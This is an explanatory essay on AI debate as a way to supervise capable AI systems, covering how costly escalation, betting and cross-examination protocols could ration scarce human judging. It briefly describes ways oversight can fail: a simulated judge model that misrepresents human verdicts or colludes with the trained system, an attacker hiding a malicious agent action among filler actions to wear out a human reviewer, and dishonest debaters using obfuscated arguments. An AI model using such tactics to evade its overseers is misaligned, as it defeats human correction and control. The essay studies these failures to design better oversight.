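# Costly escalation as a way to ration human judging in AI debate

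## AI debate and the shortage of human judging

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge, who may know much less about it than they do, decides which side won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors.

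AI systems make far more claims than people have time to judge. One possible response is to require a debater to pay, or put something at risk, before a human looks at the dispute. If debaters know better than anyone else which claims are worth disputing, this requirement might send the judge roughly the right disputes, but it might also favor the disputes of whichever side has the most to spend.

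### How a debate works

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a strong incentive to expose the other's false claims. The verdicts are used as the reward during training. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

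AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this one chain of objection and reply rather than every argument about beaches and weather. If both debaters are strong, how the chain ends is evidence about all the arguments they left out. A debater resigns when it sees no way to change the judge's mind.

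Claims too large for the judge to check directly need recursion, in which a dispute over a claim becomes a dispute over one of its parts. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge cannot count. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks for primality. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning reply. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can use this method to settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest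 amount of memory, however long it takes.

Recursion makes each act of judging small, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how small in *Debate is efficient with your time*. But recursion does not reduce the number of claims, and if anything increases it, because every claim now has parts that somebody could contest.

### Why judging is scarce

Because people would not have time to judge every debate, Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. They expected this to work because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also rely on a simulated judge. Their argument holds only if the human verdicts contain little systematic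 error and the simulation stays close to them. The main failure they anticipate is that the judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. A simulated judge therefore reduces the amount of human judging needed, but people still have to supply the verdicts it learns from and check it.

Some recent work, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (both 2026), replaces the human judge with a language model. It is unclear whether this is a safe substitute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised the accuracy of lay human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3%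 to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges still ended well ahead of the humans, but mostly because they knew more of the answers at the start. That advantage disappears on questions where the judge knows less than the debaters.

People who already review AI work show signs of strain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes, written by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months. Some of the extra approval would be reasonable if the agents' code had improved, as it may have, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They suspect habit because reviewers also left fewer comments. Practitioners in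 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when tired or short of time. In 80 of the 290 reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), agents acted under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### A reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, sending them everything may be less safe than sending them a selection. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard program that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and refers every action at or above a threshold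 to a human reviewer. Turan calls this escalation, though the guard decides what to escalate and nobody pays to do so.

The human reviewer is a formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the floor arrives at the 65th review. Turan then varied the guard's threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through unseen, and a low one wears the reviewer out.

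| Capacity (reviews) | Safest referral rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases the safest escalation rate is below 100%. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the result follows from it. The percentages also depend on a weak guard and on one person's labels, so the 64% figure should not be applied to other settings. But if people tire at all like this, a pointless review will make the next one worse in other settings too.

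An attacker can exploit a guard that refers too many actions to humans. In a further simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless fillers. Against a guard that referred 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 fillers. Against a guard that referred 26%, it failed every time until there were about 100 fillers. The attacker could add fillers for free, but would at least have had to pay for them if each referral carried a charge.

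### Terms and a running example

Suppose one debater asserts that a software change doesn't affect a company's billing, and another denies it. The debater defending the true answer is the *right side*, and its opponent is the *wrong side*. The *default* is the outcome that stands if neither debater acts, for instance that the assertion is accepted. A *hearing* is the judge's examination of one dispute, ending in a verdict. *Escalation* is a step a debater takes, at a cost, to push the dispute towards a hearing.

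The cost of escalating can be a *fee*, which the debater never gets back, or a *bond*, a deposit that the winner of the hearing gets back and the loser forfeits. The *prize*, written V, is what a debater gains by having its side accepted. For an AI system in training, the fee, bond and prize would most naturally be amounts of reward, though in other settings they could be money or computing time. *Judge accuracy*, written q, is the chance that the right side wins a hearing.

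The running example sets V = 100 and q = 0.8. Before any cost, a hearing is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 = 80 to the right side when the default goes against it, and 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the wrong side in the same position. Any scheme that uses price to tell the sides apart relies on this difference of 60, or in general (2q − 1)V. If the judge does no better than a coin toss, the difference is zero and no price can separate the sides.

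The running example assumes a fairly good judge, since an accuracy of 0.8 is towards the upper end of the range that experiments have found. Human judges reached 84% with human debaters and 78% with AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and 88% in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both, the debaters could consult a text that the judge could not see. Accuracy is lower where judges bring their own beliefs to a factual question. It was 70.1% on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), and Carro and colleagues measured 57.6% on unfamiliar science and technology. At 57.6%, a hearing is worth 57.6 to the right side and 42.4 to the wrong side, so the difference shrinks from 60 in the running example to about 15.

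### Two competitions

Debaters "competing for the judge" can mean two things. Within a single dispute, the two sides compete over the outcome, and what one wins the other loses. Across disputes, many pairs of debaters compete for the same few hearing slots, and a dispute that gets one delays or displaces an unrelated dispute.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study the queue for human attention when no agent opposes another. Several AI agents, each missing a piece of information, share one person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A central controller decides which agents ask and who gets an answer. Attention still has a price in this setting, which Wang and colleagues define as the extra cost of two tasks sharing a person instead of having one each. For example, suppose the person is free half the time and two tasks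 can only wait for an answer, at costs of 4 and 1 per period of delay. The urgent task goes first, the other waits two extra periods on average, and the price is 2. Wang and colleagues also prove that no score computed from each task alone can always put the queue in the best order. In their example, task A should go before task B when only those two are waiting, but B should go first if a third task joins. A debater's willingness to pay is also a score of this kind, since it reflects the debater's own stakes and not who else is in line.

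A fee that works well in one competition can fail in the other. Imagine 1,000 claims that all stand by default, 100 of them false, and a judge with time for 50 hearings. Every prize is 100 and q is 0.8. A hearing is worth only 20 to a wrong side, so a fee of 50 keeps every wrong side out, but that still leaves 100 disputes for 50 hearings. Raising the fee does not shorten the queue until the fee passes 80, and then every right side drops out at once. A higher fee can shorten the queue gradually only if prizes differ between disputes.

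### Who chooses what the judge hears

Charging debaters is one of several ways to fill the 50 slots. A monitor outside the dispute could instead select cases by risk score, as Turan's guard does. This form of triage needs no cooperation from the debaters and gives no advantage to the richer side, but it depends on the monitor's accuracy. Turan's guard could catch every dangerous action only by also referring nearly every safe one.

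A study of real disputes suggests one reason an outside monitor may struggle to choose what to escalate. Polymarket, a prediction market, sends contested outcomes to UMA, a system in which token holders vote on the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that language models came close to UMA's final rulings but could not predict from a market's written rules whether a dispute would arise, because disputes grew out of later events. The comparison with AI debate is loose, since foreseeing a dispute is a different task from spotting a false claim. Still, the result fits the main argument for letting debaters choose what to escalate, which is that they may know things about a claim that an outsider can't tell from reading it. The main argument against letting them choose is that they also want to win.

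Selecting claims for hearings at random requires no knowledge of the claims and gives debaters nothing to manipulate, but it can do harm when the judge is fallible. Fifty hearings drawn at random from the 1,000 claims would include about 5 false claims, of which the judge would correct 4. The other 45 claims would be true, and the judge would wrongly overturn 9 of them. If only debaters who were right escalated, and they filled the same 50 slots, the judge would correct 40 false claims and overturn no true ones. This best case for costly escalation assumes that a capable opponent is ready to contest each false claim. Where no such opponent comes forward, random audits can still help deter false claims.

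### How far the idea has been taken

Searches of the preprint literature found no published test of costly escalation in AI debate, meaning an experiment in which AI debaters give up or risk something to bring a dispute before a human judge. The nearest proposal is *Evidence Markets* (2026), a design in which language models do the judging. A model checks pieces of evidence that traders submit, and a trader who thinks the model has erred can stake money on a second ruling. If that ruling overturns the first, the trader gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise the trader loses it. Traders without real information are expected to see no profit in disputing.

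Other work includes some parts of costly escalation. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) uses bonds and arbitration to settle compensation for harm that AI agents cause, not to decide what is true. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a society of AI agents that challenge one another's claims with value at stake. A claim can end by withdrawal, by concession or under a clause its author registered in advance. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters bet from 0 to 100 on their own victory, but betting does not get them a hearing. The finding that both debaters expect to win suggests a problem for costly escalation, because a debater that overrates its chances will pay for hearings it should decline.

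The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda lists open problems about incentives in debate, such as finding the assumptions under which debate fails when AI systems strategically choose what to reveal. It does not list charging debaters to escalate to a human judge.

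## How much of a dispute the judge must read

The time people spend judging is the number of hearings multiplied by the length of each one. Fees and bonds affect the number of hearings, while the rules of the debate affect their length. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 were false and needed correcting, but the judge had time for only 50 hearings. If each hearing took half as long, the judge could hear all 100 disputes, and rationing would be unnecessary.

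### Cross-examination

In the prime-counting debate, Alice and Bob needed about thirty rounds to reach a number that the judge could check. Cross-examination is faster. Alice writes out her computation with every intermediate result, and Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a fixed rule. The debate then has three steps:

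1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with her answer.
2. Bob accepts the computation or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's values for the gate and its inputs. If they break the gate's rule, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one gate must be wrong, because a circuit with every gate right produces the right answer. If her answer is true and she has recorded each gate honestly, Bob has nothing to point to. (Bob can also win by pointing to the final gate if the value there contradicts what Alice claimed.)

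Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, and the three values take three more, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one. In another method, the debaters work down from the output one layer at a time, which takes one bit per layer plus one. If the million gates were in 1,000 layers, that would be 1,001 bits.

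The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would have to read a long transcript and do a lot of computing to reach a verdict, Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to a faulty step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any problem that efficient debate can decide, where n is the length of the input. O(log n) means that the number of bits grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n.

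For an input of a million bits, the judge would need to read an estimated 20 bits, which is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on the whole input. If the judge's own computation took n² gates, where n is the input length, the formula would give 43 bits. Reading bits at random would hardly lower the minimum, since even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or about 17 here.

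The number of bits the judge reads doesn't measure how long judging takes. Anyone can check a logic gate in seconds, but a dispute about a research project might end in a question such as whether a study has a serious flaw, which could take an expert an afternoon to answer. Cross-examination limits how many such questions reach a person, but it doesn't limit how hard they are.

The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and whether the judge can read as little in debates between real language models as the theory predicts.

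### Flaws that nobody can afford to find

With realistic debaters, the debater defending the correct answer may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments appeared in debate experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of her ten statements is false, but finding it would mean narrowing down a factor of x, and no known method can factor a large enough number in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know which statement is false either. Bob has to guess,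 and he loses if he picks a true statement.

This would harm a system of fees more than an ordinary weak judge would. If Bob's guess settles the hearing, the right side wins one time in ten, so q is 0.1. With a prize of 100, a hearing is then worth 10 to the right side and 90 to the wrong side, so a fee of 50 would keep out the right side and let in the wrong one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her full argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then go through the steps with about as much effort as Alice. If human answers are consistent, a fixed number of them is enough to settle the dispute, however long the argument is. For instance, a person judging a legal contract would read only a few sentences of it.

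The drawback is that Alice must have such an argument and be able to write all of it down. For a large software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate is attractive because it lets the debaters skip most of this.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, provided she named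 the right direction.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true. He is badly wrong about the false one, but Alice cannot find it. If she picks one of the other nine, he is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his error falls to about one point. Alice earns very little this way, so Bob wins when neither side can locate a flaw.

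The rule makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can attack a true argument by slightly lowering the probability of every part. Her argument survives this attack only if it is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. An honest Alice wins against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. A true but unstable argument loses, since the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated false one. For a safety method, rejecting a true argument is better than accepting a false one, though it leaves some true claims with no way to win.

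The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so in training he would need several updates for each of hers. His computing effort also includes a factor of 2³ᵐ, where m is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how that preprint defined stability.

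### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into m subclaims and marks each one true or false. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random and Alice must divide that one in turn. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

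Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a wrong mark. Li and colleagues use fractions rather than whole papers, and get exactly one quarter when two thirds of the papers are marked as supporting the assumption. They give this argument a sensitivity, ρ, of 4. If Alice had marked only 50 of the 99 papers, a single wrong mark could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, and ρ would be 50.

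In the general definition, each subclaim has a weight, and any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1 in total. The smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition is ρ, which mathematicians call *fractional block sensitivity*. With 66 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. With 50, each has a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob draws subclaims in proportion to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing an error. The same quantity defines stability in prover-estimator debate.

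An argument in which every step must hold has the highest possible sensitivity, so a 99-step proof has a ρ of 99. The protocol is therefore a poor fit for long deductions. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

After d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of ending on a false subclaim. Searching the whole tree would mean checking mᵈ subclaims, where m is the number of subclaims per split. If m is 99, ρ is 4 and there are three levels, ρᵈ is 64 and mᵈ is 970,299. A single run then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives this guarantee for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the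 other does. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

Charging for a hearing of only one run could deter a debater who is right, though. If Bob is right, he may win only 1 run in 64, so with a prize of 100, a run is worth about 1.6 to him and even a fee of 2 would deter him. A paid hearing would therefore have to include all 190 runs.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar tolerance for errors to do without Bob altogether. In their setup, a single AI system supplies the many human answers that a long computation relies on. If the result would stay the same with up to a share ε of those answers wrong, the judge needs to check only roughly 1/ε answers, which is on the order of 20 for a tolerance of 5%. If the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. So the judge's reading time can be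 reduced without an opponent, but reducing it seems hard unless the argument tolerates some errors or the debaters can go through all of it.

### The work moves to the debaters

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters can learn what people would answer but not how they reach it. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 such answers, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree.

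This minimum includes both the answers that Bob looks up and the judge's answers. When a debater looks up a human answer, it predicts that answer from what it learned in training. A protocol can therefore have the debaters handle questions that people would otherwise answer. Doubly-efficient debate on the same tree would leave one question for a person, but the debaters would have to work through everything else.

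| Method (99 subclaims per split, three levels, ρ = 4) | Questions for people | Subclaims the debaters work through |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes out everything and Bob points to one step | 1 | about 970,000 |
| Random draws, with a 95% chance of catching a false claim | about 190 | about 56,000 |

In the random-draw protocol, Alice marks 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims in each run, or about 56,000 over 190 runs. A dispute that needs little judging can therefore still require a lot of work from the debaters, even before any fee or bond. A debater that is right but has much less computing power than its opponent might not be able to make its case at all.

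### When the judge errs

In their simplest form, all of these savings assume that the person who answers the last question answers it correctly. In the running example, the judge is right 80% of the time. If that is the accuracy on a single step, the verdict under cross-examination is also right 80% of the time, because one step decides it.

That result assumes the judge's mistakes are random, and predictable mistakes are worse. If Alice has written out a million correct steps, a dishonest Bob needs only one that the judge will misread, and a longer argument gives him more steps to choose from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open when they introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023.

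Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for people who disagree at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and rejects one as flawed. She also predicts what share of people would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. It grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly the conclusion reacts to changes in people's answers. For a K of 1, the paper's formula gives nearly 20 million ratings, though proofs like this rarely try to keep such numbers small.

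A different weakness of random draws is that an honest Alice has to survive all 190 runs. A judge who is right 99% of the time would let her through only about 15% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time would almost never do so. One remedy is to put each final question to 25 people and take the majority, which raises the number of judgements from 190 to 4,750. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 2,700 questions, and Alice survives about 93% of the time.

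Combining several people's judgments won't correct a misconception they share. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, a somewhat larger gain than single judges made. No method they tried for combining language-model judges produced a significant improvement, even with more judges.

A few checks can also make a judge less accurate than no checks at all. In an informal experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented continents three times. The debaters had a description of the continent. The judge, a third copy, didn't have the description but could ask a fourth copy to check whether it supported a particular statement. With no checks, the judge chose the wrong side in 6 of 318 debates. With one check it chose wrongly in 28,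 and with five in 17. With 20 checks it made no mistakes, but in a smaller set of 39 debates. A weaker judge also did worse with a few checks than with none.

The stronger judge often asked about a true claim from the correct side and received a wrong answer. The weaker judge tended to confirm a true but irrelevant claim from the incorrect side, then trust the rest of that side's case. Cross-examination should prevent the weaker judge's mistake, because the opponent chooses the step and the rules determine what follows from it. It would not help if the answer about that step were wrong.

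Judges also have to check what they read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two it made no difference. The critics in those two pairings were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, taking the objection on trust instead of verifying it. Rebuttals had no measurable effect in these tests, so the judge could have read only the answer and one critique.

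Rebuttals may matter more when debaters train against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an extra round made up for a weaker judge. The same experiments needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question, because the judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room for explanations that could have helped the judge.

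## Which claims are contested, and which deserve a hearing

Shorter hearings let a judge hear more disputes, but someone still has to choose which ones. If debaters choose by paying to escalate, the judge will hear the claims debaters contest. These may not be the claims the judge is unsure about, or the ones where a mistake would do serious harm.

Each of these features can occur without the other two. Two debaters might argue over whether a word in an old memo is misspelled, when the judge can see that it is and nobody will read the memo again. The judge might not know whether a log file has an odd or even number of lines, while both debaters have counted them and agree, and nothing depends on the answer. Before a company deletes a database, both debaters might say that a backup exists, and the judge might have seen it that morning, yet the company would lose its records if they were all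 wrong.

The value of a hearing depends on the chance that the default is false, e, and on the cost of an error, L. Suppose that accepting a false claim costs as much as rejecting a true one. A hearing corrects a false default with probability q and wrongly overturns a true one with probability 1 − q, so on average it is worth

e × q × L − (1 − e) × (1 − q) × L = (e − (1 − q)) × L.

If the judge is right 80% of the time, a hearing does more good than harm only when the default has more than a 20% chance of being false. If L is 1,000, hearing a claim with a 50% chance of being false gains 300, while hearing one with a 10% chance loses 100, before counting the judge's time. So the backup does not deserve a hearing from this judge, however large the loss would be. Test-restoring the data would be a better check.

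A debater decides whether to escalate based on its own prize and chance of winning, not on L or e. Escalation therefore sends the judge the right claims only to the extent that contested claims are also likely to be false and to have serious consequences if decided wrongly.

### Betting on the verdict

In his essay *Of arguments and wagers*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed a way to find out whether a dispute is worth hearing. Two people, Alice and Bob, want to convince a judge who has much less time and knowledge than they do. In the simplest version, the judge asks each of them to bet $100 on winning the argument. If either refuses, the judge treats the matter as settled. If both accept, the judge hears them out and the winner collects. They are betting on what the judge will conclude, which may differ from the truth.

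The bets can be at uneven odds. Suppose Alice and Bob will each risk 20 to win 10. This makes sense only if each expects to win at least two times in three, and they cannot both be right. The judge can take the other side of both bets, collect 20 from the loser, pay 10 to the winner and keep 10. This profit pays for the judge's time, and because it is the same whoever wins, it gives the judge no reason to favor either side.

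Small bets reveal little, since a debater may accept poor odds just to get a chance to persuade the judge. Christiano's example is someone who risks ten cents to win one. The judge therefore keeps raising the stakes until either Alice and Bob will bet at nearly the same odds or the gap between their odds is large enough to pay for a hearing. If both accept odds that give Alice an 80% chance, for example, the judge can infer without hearing the argument that she would probably have won.

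To see how large the stakes must be, imagine that the judge sells each side a ticket that pays x if that side wins. Alice will pay up to p_A × x for hers, where p_A is her own estimate of her chance of winning, and Bob will pay up to p_B × x. The judge pays out x once, so the profit is at most

(p_A + p_B − 1) × x.

If Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and a hearing takes 30 minutes, with each minute worth 1, a winning ticket has to pay 150. Each of them then pays 90 for a ticket, but the two bets cannot both be good value. They would do better to look for the source of their disagreement first, perhaps by doing more research, consulting an expert or paying for the judge's opinion on one key point.

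### Bets on parts of an argument

Christiano expected bets on whole claims to save little time. Letting Alice and Bob bet on the intermediate claims in their arguments saves more. If Alice summarizes a study, Bob can offer a summary he considers fairer, and they can bet on which one the judge would find more helpful. If that dispute rests on further claims, they can bet on those too. The judge never evaluates most of these claims and learns only the odds on them.

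In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob argue about the number of trees in North America. As in the prime-counting debate, they can keep dividing the disputed total, first by country, until they disagree about the trees on a single hill. A lie about one hill is easy to expose, so neither should be willing to bet much on it. If both are honest but have different information, they agree on the parts where they can, and their remaining disagreements are about probabilities.

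The judge interprets each claim as it would have sounded at the start of the argument, so Bob can't win a bet that an algorithm is "efficient" by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning. But the judge does use facts learned along the way. A later paper, *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), shows why this matters with the example of a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that rice is unhealthy. A third, who is helping the buyer choose between those two offers, offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who forgets the third fact before choosing a meal will eat rice, although boiled legumes are the best choice. A judge who carried only the verdicts of smaller disputes into the larger one could make the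 same mistake.

### Attention points

For long arguments with many bets, Christiano replaces money with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of the judge's time. The total supply matches the time the judge is willing to spend on the whole subject. A debater who runs out of points can make no more claims and take up no more of the judge's time. If debaters cannot buy extra points, the richer side has no direct way to buy more hearings.

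The stakes still have to be small enough that a debater doesn't run out of points through bad luck. For N similar claims, Christiano suggests staking at most 1/√N of the debater's points on each, so a debater with 100 points and 100 claims could stake up to 10 per claim. The limit uses a square root because wins and losses largely cancel over N even bets, leaving a typical net gain or loss of √N times the stake.

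At Christiano's limit, that typical swing is 10 × 10 = 100 points, the debater's whole supply. A debater whose 100 bets were all coin tosses would run out of points about 32% of the time. Halving each stake to 5 points would reduce this to about 5%. Accepting the 32% risk lets 100 points support stakes totaling 1,000, so about 100 minutes of judging can cover claims that would take 1,000 minutes to hear. The saving can grow exponentially if each claim rests on a recursive argument of its own.

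Christiano left many details open. The judge has to know how long a hearing would take before deciding whether the gap in odds would pay for it. He was unsure whether the judge should guess this or the debaters should bet on it too. He thought the scheme would work best for people who often argue about similar topics. The scheme also uses a lot of the debaters' time to save the judge's, which suits AI debaters better than human ones. He thought the scheme was simple enough to try, and hoped a trial would show why it fails.

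### The condition for a hearing

Economists who study lawsuits similarly ask why some go to trial when a settlement would save both sides the cost. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives the example of a plaintiff who would receive $100,000 by winning. She thinks she has a 70% chance, and a trial would cost her $20,000, so she will accept any settlement above $50,000. The defendant thinks her chance is 50% and would spend $25,000 on a trial, so he will pay up to $75,000. Both prefer a settlement of $60,000 to a trial. But if he thought her chance was 20%, he would pay no more than $45,000, and they would go to court.

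The same reasoning applies to two debaters competing for a prize V. Debater A expects a hearing to leave it with p_A × V − c_A, where c_A is what the hearing costs it, and B expects p_B × V − c_B. A settlement has to give each of them at least this much, and there is only V to divide. The dispute must therefore go to a hearing if the two amounts add up to more than V:

(p_A × V − c_A) + (p_B × V − c_B) > V,

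which simplifies to

p_A + p_B > 1 + (c_A + c_B) / V.

In the running example, if a hearing costs each side 10, the two sides go to a hearing only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. High confidence on one side isn't enough. If A gives itself a 90% chance and B agrees, B gives itself 10%, so the estimates add up to exactly 1 and they settle. Shavell explains that a trial happens when a plaintiff is more confident than the defendant thinks she should be.

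Litigants go to trial when p_A + p_B − 1, multiplied by the prize, exceeds their own costs. In Christiano's scheme, p_A + p_B − 1 multiplied by the stakes determines the judge's profit, and the judge hears a dispute when this amount covers the judge's time.

Shavell (1981) showed in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* that once a case has begun, making the loser pay both sides' costs makes trial more likely, because when both sides are optimistic about winning, each expects the other to pay. A forfeited bond has a similar effect.

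The condition assumes that debaters can settle. In AI debate, they might settle by agreeing on a probability that divides the reward, or on a weaker version of the claim. If the prize is 100, both debaters know that the judge is right 80% of the time, and each would lose 10 by going to a hearing, the right side should get between 70 and 90 in a settlement. The judge then learns, without a hearing, that both debaters think one side has a much better case.

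If the rules allow only full acceptance or full rejection, the debater that loses under the default alone decides whether to escalate. With an escalation penalty of 10, even the wrong side would escalate, since a hearing is worth 20 to it. Allowing partial settlements would therefore settle some disputes that an all-or-nothing rule would send to the judge.

### Which cases reach trial

Shavell reports that over 96% of civil cases in American state courts ended without a trial. Not all of these settled, because courts also dismiss cases or decide them on written motions. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the American settlement rate at about two thirds and say it is often 20% or lower in other countries.

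Their article reviews a theory that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. In the theory, every case is a point on a line, with a legal standard somewhere along it. The plaintiff wins the cases on one side of the standard and loses those on the other. Both parties know the standard, but each makes a random error in placing the case. If the plaintiff places it exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation to the defendant's side, they estimate her chances of winning at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If instead they place it two and three standard deviations to the defendant's side, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only 2 points.

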